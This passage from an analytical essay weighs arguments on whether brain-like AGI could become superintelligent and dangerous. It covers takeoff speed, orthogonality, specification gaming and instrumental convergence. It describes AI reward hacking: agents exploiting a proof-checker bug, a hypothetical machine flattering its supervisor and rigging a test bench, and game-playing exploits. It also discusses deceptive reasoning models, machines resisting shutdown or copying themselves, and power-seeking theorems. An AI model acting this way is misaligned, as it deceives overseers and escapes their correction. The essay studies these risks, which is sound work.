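But enlarging the network might not help much. Among people, brain size predicts intelligence only weakly. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined the results of many studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24, so differences in brain volume account for about 6 per cent of the variation in test scores. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person but can't do science, although nearly all of its extra neurons are in the cerebellum. These comparisons are a reason not to assume that a brain-like AGI with ten times as many neurons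 would be ten times as clever. But they are weak evidence about what a much larger human-style cortex could do, because human brains vary in size by much less than a factor of ten.

Board games provide the clearest case of a learning program that kept improving past human level. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from only the rules, by playing against itself, and was far better than any human after three days. Byrnes expects something similar from brain-like AGI. He thinks a program that starts without human knowledge does most of the hard work in reaching the level of a skilled person, and a little more research and training should then take it well beyond that level.

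Go is an unusually favourable example, because its rules determine who has won. No such rule exists for general intelligence, and people may be unable to judge answers that are better than their own. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could halt self-improvement. They describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Several agents objected and tried to alert the organizers. A system trained on the checker's scores would have learned to cheat without improving at mathematics.

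### Whether intelligence is in the brain at all

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, rejects the view of intelligence behind premise 4. His essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) denies that intelligence is a property of a brain that engineers can increase in isolation. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, which describes the brain as one part of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. Chollet thinks that people's environment currently limits their intelligence more than their brains do, and that most human intelligence is stored in civilization.

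He also argues, in a passage Mind Matters (2018) quotes, that a single human brain cannot design an intelligence greater than its own, because none of the billions that have existed has done so. But the same reasoning would have implied in 1900 that people could not build an aeroplane. His argument also concerns one person working alone for one lifetime, whereas AI researchers work in large groups and start from what earlier groups discovered. A thousand copies of a machine could do the same.

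Chollet's more theoretical argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He infers that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is specialized for being an octopus.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He points out that the theorem counts every possible world equally, including worlds in which the past is no guide to the future. The real world has patterns, and some methods can find more of them than others. He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. A very narrow method always predicts heads with a probability of 73 per cent. A more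 general one, Laplace's rule of succession, starts out knowing nothing about the bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives

probability of heads next = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. Given enough throws, the rule will learn almost any bias, whereas the narrow method works for only one. But if the coin keeps alternating between heads and tails, the rule will go on giving heads a probability of about 50 per cent, while a person will soon see the pattern. The person's method is more general than Laplace's rule, and the theorem does not rule out a machine method that is more general still. Yudkowsky adds that humans have walked on the Moon, though this is not part of the problem of being human in the way that living on the seabed is part of the problem of being an octopus.

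The point about culture is harder to answer. Chollet cites reports that children who grew up without human company never developed normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could develop without company, because human children nearly always had it, but that an engineer might still design a mind that could. He returns to Go, where human masters also pass their skill on to students. The first AlphaGo began by learning from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero learned without them. Yudkowsky also notes that humanity as a whole had no outside teacher, so it must have taught itself. Byrnes gives the example of deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a sign language with its own grammar although no adult had taught them one.

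These replies show that minds can create culture, but not that they can do it quickly. The Nicaraguan children needed one another, and science took many generations. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a critique of Bostrom's book, suggests that people became individually intelligent because they needed to model one another in order to plan together, which would make individual and collective intelligence hard to separate. A brain-like AGI could avoid much of the delay by reading what people have written. It would still have to learn from people or from practice what nobody has written down, such as how to keep an unreliable machine running.

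If intelligence depends on institutions, adding more thinkers might also achieve little. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important discoveries to estimate that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the limited attention of scientists, who can read only a tiny part of what their colleagues publish. A commenter who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said instead that the first experiments were simple enough for many laboratories to do, but the next ones were far more difficult. He also doubted that science would keep its current pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. Machines that merged their learning would be less limited by attention, but they would face the same increasingly difficult experiments.

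### Whether progress would slow down

Thorstad makes this difficulty central to his case against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by 2014 this took eighteen times as much research effort as it had in 1971. Thorstad expects AI research to become harder in the same way, whoever does it, because the remaining ideas will be harder for any researcher to find.

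Genewein and colleagues take up the same figure and reach a more optimistic conclusion. Training eighteen times as many human researchers takes years, whereas a company could run about twenty times as many artificial ones within hours by taking computers off other work. They also estimate how quickly the supply of computing power grows when better chips, higher spending and more efficient programs are combined:

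1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11 times a year.

At a growth rate rounded to tenfold a year, an eighteenfold increase takes about fifteen months. They warn that each of the three factors is uncertain and that the growth may not last.

Bostrom's formula for the speed of an intelligence explosion helps to show what the two sides disagree about. It divides the effort that goes into improving a machine by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose that effort grows as Iᵃ and difficulty as Iᵇ, where I is the machine's intelligence. Then

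rate of improvement ∝ Iᵃ ÷ Iᵇ = Iᵃ⁻ᵇ.

If a − b equals 1, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If it is more than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is less than 1, each takes longer. Diminishing returns make b positive, but they rule out an explosion only if a is too small to compensate. The formula also assumes a sensible unit of intelligence, and nobody has measured a or b.

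Thorstad gives evidence that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains. How small these gains are depends partly on the scale. In the Elo system, which rates chess players, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Linear progress was also enough for chess programs to surpass every human player.

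He also criticizes Chalmers for assuming that more intelligent designers will always produce proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers's main evidence comes from the earliest days of computing, when there were many easy discoveries left to make. Rapid growth at the start of a process is a poor guide to its later course. For example, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

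This is a strong case against endless acceleration, but premise 4 requires much less. Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will rapidly become many times more intelligent than people, perhaps thousands of times, and he allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder a process that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Many copies of a machine somewhat better than von Neumann would already be a superintelligence by the definition used here. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position on LLMs. Its abstract calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but says it is credible that self-improvement could produce changes that matter for safety within a short time. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, goes further, replying to recent sceptics and arguing that people should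 take the hypothesis more seriously.

### How suddenly it might arrive

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from human level, or somewhat below it, to superintelligence. Byrnes expects it to be very short. He guesses that it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive sign that brain-like AI could lead to AGI to superintelligence. A team of fifteen would complete 30 person-years of research in two years, which is also his upper limit for calendar time. At the lower limit, a single training run would reach both points, perhaps in the same week. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which, by his account, the same step takes millions of person-years of research.

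The main reason for the difference is that Byrnes thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that LLMs lack. LLMs became useful early because they imitate human text, and he thinks improving them then took enormous amounts of computing and engineering. Imitation wouldn't make a brain-like AGI useful early, because it would learn as people do. A person who hears a sentence she doesn't understand asks what it means instead of just repeating it. By the time a machine that learns this way could do intellectual work that LLMs can't, Byrnes thinks its designers would already have solved nearly all the problems in building superintelligence. Self-improvement might shorten the last stage, but his forecast doesn't depend on it.

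Supporters of a gradual takeoff, such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano, expect weaker versions to come first. Designers could use speed, size and copying to compensate for a poor algorithm, so machines would already have used up many of the digital advantages by the time they reached human level. Byrnes replies that slow progress would require a bottleneck that lets machines become impressive but keeps them from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He adds that once people understand the brain in outline, they will have about 100,000 neuroscience papers to help them with the details.

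A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that the first impressive brain-like program might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn the same things, and that closing that gap could take years. Its writer points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of an LLM, yet LLMs took many years to develop. He also expects companies to combine early brain-like programs with LLMs and with imitation of human data, so that they become useful sooner and improve more smoothly. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor, someone with a much larger cluster would train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

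Past progress gives a rough idea of how long the 1,000-fold gap might last. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three a year, or perhaps six on newer estimates, mostly through many small improvements. A 1,000-fold improvement would take about six years at the first rate and four at the second. Byrnes rejects the comparison. In a note added to his post in July 2026, he calls the usual story about these improvements somewhat misleading and says that where it is true, the cause is LLMs' reliance on data and computing power, which brain-like AGI would not share.

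The history of Go supports each side in part. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best in about 25 hours. But Go programs took many years to go from amateur to champion, and by the reply's estimate, a program needs 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. A company could supply that much within weeks if it had tested its machine on a small computer, but not if it was already using all its chips.

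Byrnes is right that supporters of the gradual view cannot be sure which bottleneck will persist. But his own forecast requires every serious bottleneck to disappear before the machines become impressive, and he admits that new technologies seldom develop that way. A takeoff of several years therefore seems more likely than one of a few weeks, though there is no good reason to rule out the shorter one. Byrnes thinks deliberate delay would realistically add months at best, and only if one group were far ahead and kept its algorithm secret.

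### What the AI of 2026 shows

AI systems that were not copied from a brain already surpass most people at some very hard intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues list recent examples. OpenAI has used AI to construct a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, for the case in which an outside force acts on the fluid. It has also released hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. Another AI system translated Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Models now improve so fast on standard tests of mathematics, science and reasoning that researchers struggle to write new tests before the old ones become too easy.

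Some of the mathematical claims are recent, and OpenAI has said that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. Even if only a fraction of them hold up, a machine can surpass humans in mathematics without working like a brain. This directly supports the conclusion of premise 4 in one field. It is only indirect evidence about a brain-like AGI, because nobody has built one, and a machine that is superhuman at proofs can still fail at ordinary tasks.

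Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. They report a fairly broad consensus that current methods are missing something, such as the ability to keep learning after training, and say that models still struggle to make reliable decisions in interactive settings. They also discuss a possible "abstraction barrier" that would limit models to the concepts in their training data. For example, a model trained only on texts written before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, because it would lack the necessary concepts and might be unable to form them. If this barrier is real, today's test results show only that models have mastered ideas humans already had. The barrier would be less of a problem for a machine that used the brain's method, since human brains did form the concepts behind general relativity.

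The new results challenge Byrnes's claim that LLMs will never reach AGI, however much engineers add to them. In 2025 he argued that imitation naturally limits them to existing human knowledge, and that it is unclear how to improve them beyond that. A correct proof of an open problem exceeds this limit, at least if the limit is what people already know. Byrnes can reply that mathematics and programming are the easiest fields in which to exceed it, because a computer can check a formal proof or test a translated program against the original, so a system can keep trying until it succeeds. Nothing on Genewein and colleagues' list comes close to passing his own test, which is for an AI to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

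Most people would fail that test too, so it is a demanding standard for human-level intelligence. Longer projects with no automatic checker, such as running a laboratory for a year, would test the disagreement more fairly. Researchers still dispute how much of such work AI can do without people to plan it and correct mistakes. Byrnes wrote that the question would probably be settled quite soon. If he is wrong about LLMs, they might reach superintelligence first, or find the cortex's algorithm themselves.

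## Where the machine's goals would come from

A very intelligent machine would be good at getting what it wanted. Premise 5 is that its reward function, not its intelligence, would determine what it wanted. Here, a machine "wants" an outcome if it reliably chooses the actions it expects to produce that outcome, whether or not it feels anything. The argument for the premise starts with the brain. Byrnes thinks one set of brain structures does most of the learning and another supplies the motives.

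### Two subsystems

Byrnes calls the first set the learning subsystem. It makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, cerebellum, hippocampus, amygdala and striatum. Its outputs are useless early in life, perhaps just twitches, and become useful only through learning. The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it runs on rules the genome specifies. For example, when a person is undernourished, the steering subsystem makes them hungry, lowers their fertility and starts to reward the cortex for finding food.

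In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that a squirrel's cortex and a human's could run roughly the same learning algorithm and still learn different behavior, each suited to its species, because they receive different rewards. As a simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a person's might reward rising in status.

The division would also explain why the brain processes vision twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem. Mice run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. The genome cannot connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its categories from experience and which of its neurons will respond to such a shape cannot be predicted. The superior colliculus has innate wiring, so the genome can connect it directly to the circuits for running away.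 By the same reasoning, the steering subsystem has no built-in way to recognize debt, popularity or soy sauce. People can still come to want or fear these things, but only through something the steering subsystem can detect.

The neuroscientists Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, discuss recent surveys of every type of neuron in the mouse brain. The surveys found the greatest variety in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and other deep regions, while different areas of the cortex mostly repeat the same types. Many researchers had expected the cortex to have the most types, and one had guessed as many as 1,000. Chen and Macosko argue that a general learning algorithm can grow by adding copies of one circuit, but each innate behaviour needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence and in step with breathing.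 They also cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itching, nausea or apparent feelings of isolation. In rare human cases, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair, shame or extreme generosity.

Their paper has not yet passed peer review, and the evidence is indirect because a region with few types of neuron could still have detailed innate wiring. The stimulation experiments show that deep regions can produce motives, but not that every motive begins there.

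Many researchers reject the idea that the cortex starts almost blank. By Byrnes's account, they include evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind contains many specialized modules that evolution shaped for particular jobs. Others compare a newborn's cortex to a neural network that evolution has already trained. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and many people who build computer models of the cortex side with Byrnes.

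The two subsystems also resemble the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s in which a mammalian brain grew on top of a reptilian one. The earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all the supposed layers. Byrnes rejects the theory, as do Chen and Macosko, and all three divide the brain by what its parts do rather than by when they evolved. Even fruit flies have a structure for learning and separate circuits for innate responses.

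If Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker are right, copying the entire newborn cortex might also copy some human motives, but copying only its learning rule would not. The dispute therefore matters less to premise 5 than to neuroscience, unless the learning rule does not work without the innate structure.

### The learning loop

In the kind of system Byrnes has in mind, a world model first predicts what would happen if the person or machine carried out a plan. A value function, which is a learned estimate of how good each situation is, then scores the prediction, and the system chooses the plan with the best score. Carrying out that plan produces some actual reward, and the system uses the difference between the expected and actual results to correct the value function.

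A common rule for the correction is temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate of the value of situation s, r is the reward, and s′ is the next situation. γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons signal this kind of error.

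Suppose that a child has never had cake, that eating it gives a reward of 10, and that α is 0.5 and γ is 1. At first she gives no value to cake or to the white box it comes in. The first slice raises the value of eating cake from 0 to 5. The next time she sees the box, it leads to something worth 5, so the value of the box rises from 0 to 2.5, and the second slice raises the value of eating cake to 7.5. The third time, the value of the box rises to 5. Value spreads backwards from the cake to the box, and later to the bakery. She comes to want to visit the bakery, although her steering subsystem responds to sugar and can't recognize a bakery.

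An adult's wish to get out of debt would have a similar but longer history. It is a learned goal, and Byrnes thinks all such goals trace back to innate drives, including the drives behind friendship and justice as well as hunger. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* gives several reasons. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting as well as aggression. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. Byrnes also accepts Hume's law, the principle that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do.

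The MuZero case is the most useful of these for premise 5 because MuZero is the type of program he expects. Hume's law is about which statements follow logically from others, so it does not settle what could cause a brain to care about something.

Anyone who copied only the learning subsystem would have to write a reward function before the machine did anything useful, as they would with MuZero. The drives the machine needs in order to learn at all, such as curiosity, would not substitute for a reward function for long. Byrnes thinks programmers could probably turn curiosity off after the early stages, because a machine trying to build a better solar cell would by then look for information as a means to that end.

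Programmers would choose a reward function based on what they wanted the machine to do. Byrnes bets that almost any machine-learning researcher building a money-making AI would write a reward function that involved a bank balance. No animal has a drive like that. The resulting machine might understand jealousy, loyalty and fairness very well, since it would need to predict people to do business with them, but it would treat these motives as facts about its customers. It could reason like a person without sharing any of the goals that people pursue for their own sake.

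Byrnes cites highly capable sociopaths as evidence that this combination is possible, since they can answer questions about ethics correctly without being moved by the answers. His evidence comes partly from a couple of people he knew, and such people still have many ordinary human drives. The example therefore supports only the conclusion that someone can lack much of the usual concern for others and still be intelligent.

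### Whether a smarter machine would choose better goals

The general version of this claim is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

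Bostrom specifies that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. It doesn't cover how likely any goal is, or how easily people could give a machine the goal they chose. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that discussions of AI risk often treat the possibility of hostile goals as if it showed that they were likely. The criticism is fair where discussions do this. Showing that bad goals are likely requires looking at how people would actually build and train the machine.

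Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily see what is right and want it, because even if moral beliefs can motivate, other desires might be strong enough to override them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. He may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

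Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal. Someone brought up to count sand could one day ask whether it was worth doing, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence could not do the same. If a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go can work out that it will lose if turned off, they ask, why could it not also work out that killing everyone is bad? But a program with only instrumental intelligence might never consider anything beyond the board.

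The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would need a standard for comparing that goal with others. Until it changes its goal, its only standard is the one it started with. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice led to, and would nearly always keep its original goal. It might switch in odd cases, such as if a more powerful machine promised it 10¹⁷ paperclips for switching and threatened to destroy every paperclip in reach if it refused.

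The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer could not come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, by some standard it already had. He concedes that some questions would remain open if objective moral truths exist.

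Häggström's answer works for a machine with one explicit, fixed goal. A brain-like AGI's value function would contain many learned desires that could conflict, and new rewards would keep changing them. So Müller and Cannon are probably right that its goals could shift as it thought about them, but they do not show that the goals would shift towards human ethics. People who give up counting sand usually do so because they are bored or lonely, or feel guilty about neglecting their families, and by Byrnes's account these feelings depend on innate drives. He compares a moral argument with no such drive behind it to telling someone that she ought to put pebbles in her ears because there are none in them, which would not persuade her however clever she was.

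An emulation of a person's brain, such as the scanned physicist's, might start with that person's motives, but Bostrom warns that copying errors or later enhancements could corrupt them.

### Two arguments that a copied brain would be safe

Jeff Hawkins divides the brain much as Byrnes does but reaches the opposite conclusion about risk. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he writes that the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, learns a model of the world, and that this model has no goals or values of its own. In Byrnes's paraphrase, the model is like a map lying on a table. Hawkins attributes greed and the instinct for self-preservation to what he calls the old brain, which he does not propose to copy.

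Byrnes grants each of these points, but replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. A useful AGI would need a replacement for the old brain, and its behaviour would depend heavily on what that replacement was. He also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins identifies "we" with the model in the neocortex and writes that we can imagine a better future, which the old brain could ruin. But a model without goals would have no reason to prefer one future to another.

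Hawkins is right that copying the cortex's learning method would not copy the fear of death, and people could safely do a lot with a machine that only answered questions about its map. But they may not be able to build the map without giving the machine any drives. In Hawkins's own theory, the cortex learns about objects by moving the senses over them, so something has to decide where to move them next, and even a rule that favours informative movements is a simple reward function.

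In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then led AI research at Facebook, argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two went together in primate evolution. Intelligence helped our ancestors to dominate, but it does not create the wish to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the males fight mainly over females. AI systems did not have to survive natural selection, so they do not need a survival instinct.

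This argument supports premise 5. Zador and LeCun themselves say that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. They reject premise 6 because they expect people to set acceptable goals.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell challenged them in a public discussion, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. It has no survival instinct, but it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not fetch coffee afterward. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would omit safeguards from the objective, just as only foolish carmakers would omit brakes. He added that if the safeguards proved inadequate, the designers could change the objective directly, which parents and lawmakers cannot do with a human being. He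 mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks some years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.

Russell took the Facebook case as evidence for his side, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and had to replace it afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that the two sides differed partly over how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance that people could solve the problem, but Russell was not.

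LeCun makes a good point about direct control, and Byrnes partly agrees. Evolution had to shape human drives by trial and error over many generations, whereas programmers can write a machine's drives themselves. This is one reason Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. But a safeguard has to be written as code, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write a reward function for "do whatever my supervisor wants".

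LeCun suggested that part of the objective could be trainable, so that handlers could teach a machine to behave. Byrnes considers a similar proposal in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), in which programmers collect examples of good and bad behaviour, train a classifier to tell them apart, and use it as the reward function. He expects a powerful learner to find behaviour that the classifier scores highly for the wrong reasons. When engineers push an LLM too hard towards high scores from such a classifier, it may harmlessly print the word "bean" over and over. No brain-like AGI exists to test this on, but Byrnes thinks one would stay competent while it pursued the wrong thing, because its competence would come from the same reward-driven learning.

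### One algorithm, two reward functions

Suppose a laboratory starts two identical brain-like AGIs and sets both to work on solar cells. The first gets one point whenever its supervisor presses an approval button. The second gets a score equal to the percentage efficiency that a test bench reports for its latest cell.

At first the two machines behave alike, because better cells both please the supervisor and raise the reading. Then the first machine learns that she responds well to clear reports, and even better to reports that leave out the failures. If she approves six out of ten honest reports and eight out of ten flattering ones, its value function will settle near 0.6 for honesty and 0.8 for flattery. It also has good reason to study what she checks and when she is tired, because she presses the button in the same way for a machine that does nothing wrong and for one that never gets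 caught.

The second machine has no reason to flatter anyone, but it has every reason to study the test bench. The bench measures a cell's electrical output and divides it by the light that is supposed to fall on the cell, say 1,000 watts per square metre. If the machine turns up the lamp to 1,500 watts, a cell with a true efficiency of 20 per cent gives a reading of

0.20 × 1,500 ÷ 1,000 = 30 per cent.

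That is a bigger improvement than years of honest work might bring. The same learning algorithm has therefore produced machines with two different goals, approval and a high number on a meter. Each machine pursues better solar cells only as a means to its goal.

Both machines are examples of specification gaming, which means earning a high reward by satisfying the reward function as written but not as its designers intended. Some existing programs do the same. One learning to play Tetris paused the game indefinitely so that it could not lose. Another, in the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, circled, hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. The laboratory's staff can bolt down the lamp and audit the reports, but this removes only the loopholes they have found. Byrnes adds that designers want a machine that finds solutions they would never have thought of, and that there is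 no clear line between an ingenious solution and a loophole.

Natural reward functions can also fail when the environment changes. Chen and Macosko mention caribou, which migrate according to the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the herds still migrate at the same time of year and arrive at the wrong time for the plants. Similarly, people still enjoy sugar as they did when it was scarce.

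A machine can also end up with goals that differ from its reward function. In training, the supervisor always looked pleased when she pressed the button, so the first machine could have learned to value either her pleasure or the press itself, and its past rewards would be the same. Once the laboratory gives it a robot arm that can reach the button, the machine will press the button if it values the press. If it values her pleasure, it may leave the button alone, even though pressing it would produce a reward.

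Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its rewards in familiar situations, then follows that goal in a new situation where it no longer matches the rewards. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this clearly in 2022 with a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, apparently because it had learned to go right rather than to collect the coin.

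The machine that valued its supervisor's pleasure had, by luck, misgeneralized in a way its designers would welcome. Byrnes expects misgeneralization to generally make matters worse, but he thinks people exaggerate how often it would matter in a machine that never stops learning. If the second machine had come to value lead because its best early cells contained lead, a few poor readings would correct it.

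He makes two exceptions. Some actions are irreversible, so the correction comes too late, as when a machine edits its own reward function or sends a copy of itself to another computer. An agent may also avoid an experience because it foresees that the experience would change what it wants. People refuse addictive drugs for this reason, and a machine that valued its supervisor's pleasure might refuse to touch the button.

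### Why language models are different

LLMs give sensible advice when asked for help with making paperclips, so worries about specification gaming can seem dated to anyone who uses a chatbot. Byrnes agrees that the LLMs of 2025 generally seem nice, but he attributes this to a way of learning that brains do not have.

An LLM produces text by outputting what it would have predicted in a human text, so it does what it has observed. People, by contrast, imitate because they want to. Someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but she joins the queue only if she wants some. People are also more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it than if someone they despise does. An LLM needs no such motive to copy writers' habits and apparent values along with their sentences. It copies the bad ones too, which may be why an early version of Microsoft's Bing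 chatbot made death threats.

Developers then adjust the LLM with reinforcement learning. One form uses ratings from people or from other AI systems. Another, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, pays for answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. Byrnes illustrates the contribution of each stage with figures, which he calls somewhat made up, for the chance that a model produces a difficult proof:

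| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random settings | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1 per cent |
| After training on ratings | 1 per cent |
| After training on checkable answers | 30 per cent |

He concludes that about 99 per cent of an LLM's competence comes from imitation. His own figures, counted in powers of ten, give 47 out of 49.5, or 95 per cent. Success rate is another reasonable measure, and a user would notice that checkable rewards had raised it from 1 in 100 to almost 1 in 3.

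Reinforcement learning grew quickly in 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training alone had raised one of its models' scores on a difficult mathematics competition from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent, with no worked examples from people after the initial stage. In July xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on a scale comparable to the initial training. Byrnes warns against reading too much into the amount of computing, because most of it is used to generate attempts and comparatively little to change the network. In his revised series, he still says LLMs get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation. Companies seldom publish enough about their training for outsiders to check whether this is true of the 2026 models.

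Byrnes expects the shift to have a downside. Ratings select for behaviour that looks nice, but they cannot distinguish a model that will stay nice from one that will turn on its users when it gets the chance. He thinks most nice behaviour learned by imitation is sincere, because most nice behaviour in human writing is sincere. Checkable rewards select for success by any means, and he cites reports from heavy users that the newer "reasoning" models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. Some of this happened because faulty tests let models pass by cheating, and developers can fix those tests. The reports are informal, so they are weak evidence about how much the training changes a model's goals.

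The contrast between LLMs and brain-like AGI is therefore weaker than it was before 2025, but it remains. Even an LLM that undergoes heavy reinforcement learning starts with patterns of human behaviour, and the rewards reinforce some of them more than others. A brain-like AGI would start without such patterns. Its builders could also train it to imitate people, but Byrnes thinks any safety they gained this way would come at the expense of the machine's ability to go beyond what people already know. The mathematical proofs of 2026 cast some doubt on this trade-off.

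## What the machine would do

Premise 6 is that even a brain-like AGI that wasn't designed to hurt people would probably harm them while pursuing some other goal, because they were in its way or had something it could use.

### Means that suit many goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Unless its designers take special care, it has reasons to do three things that have little to do with chess: stop people from switching it off, for the same reason as Russell's coffee robot; get more computers, so that it can examine more moves; and keep anyone from changing its goal.

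Bostrom developed this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. His list of means includes survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The machine whose only goal is to count the sand on Boracay would have much the same reasons to seek them as the chess robot.

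Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these means. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goal from the claim that the agent will therefore seek power. Most people could get more of what they want with a billion dollars, but few organize their lives around making that much, because it would take years of effort and they care about other things. The second claim therefore needs its own support.

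### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to provide some of that support mathematically. They describe the world as a set of states and an agent's choices as moves between them. An optimal policy is a way of choosing moves that collects the most reward possible.

Suppose that a machine can either let people switch it off or stay on. If it lets them, it enters the state Off and remains there. If it stays on, it can move to state A, B or C and remain there. The machine cares only about where it ends up, and its preferences are equally likely to put any of the four states first. The chance that it does best by avoiding shutdown is then

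3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75 per cent.

If staying on led to 99 possible states instead of three, the chance would be 99 per cent.

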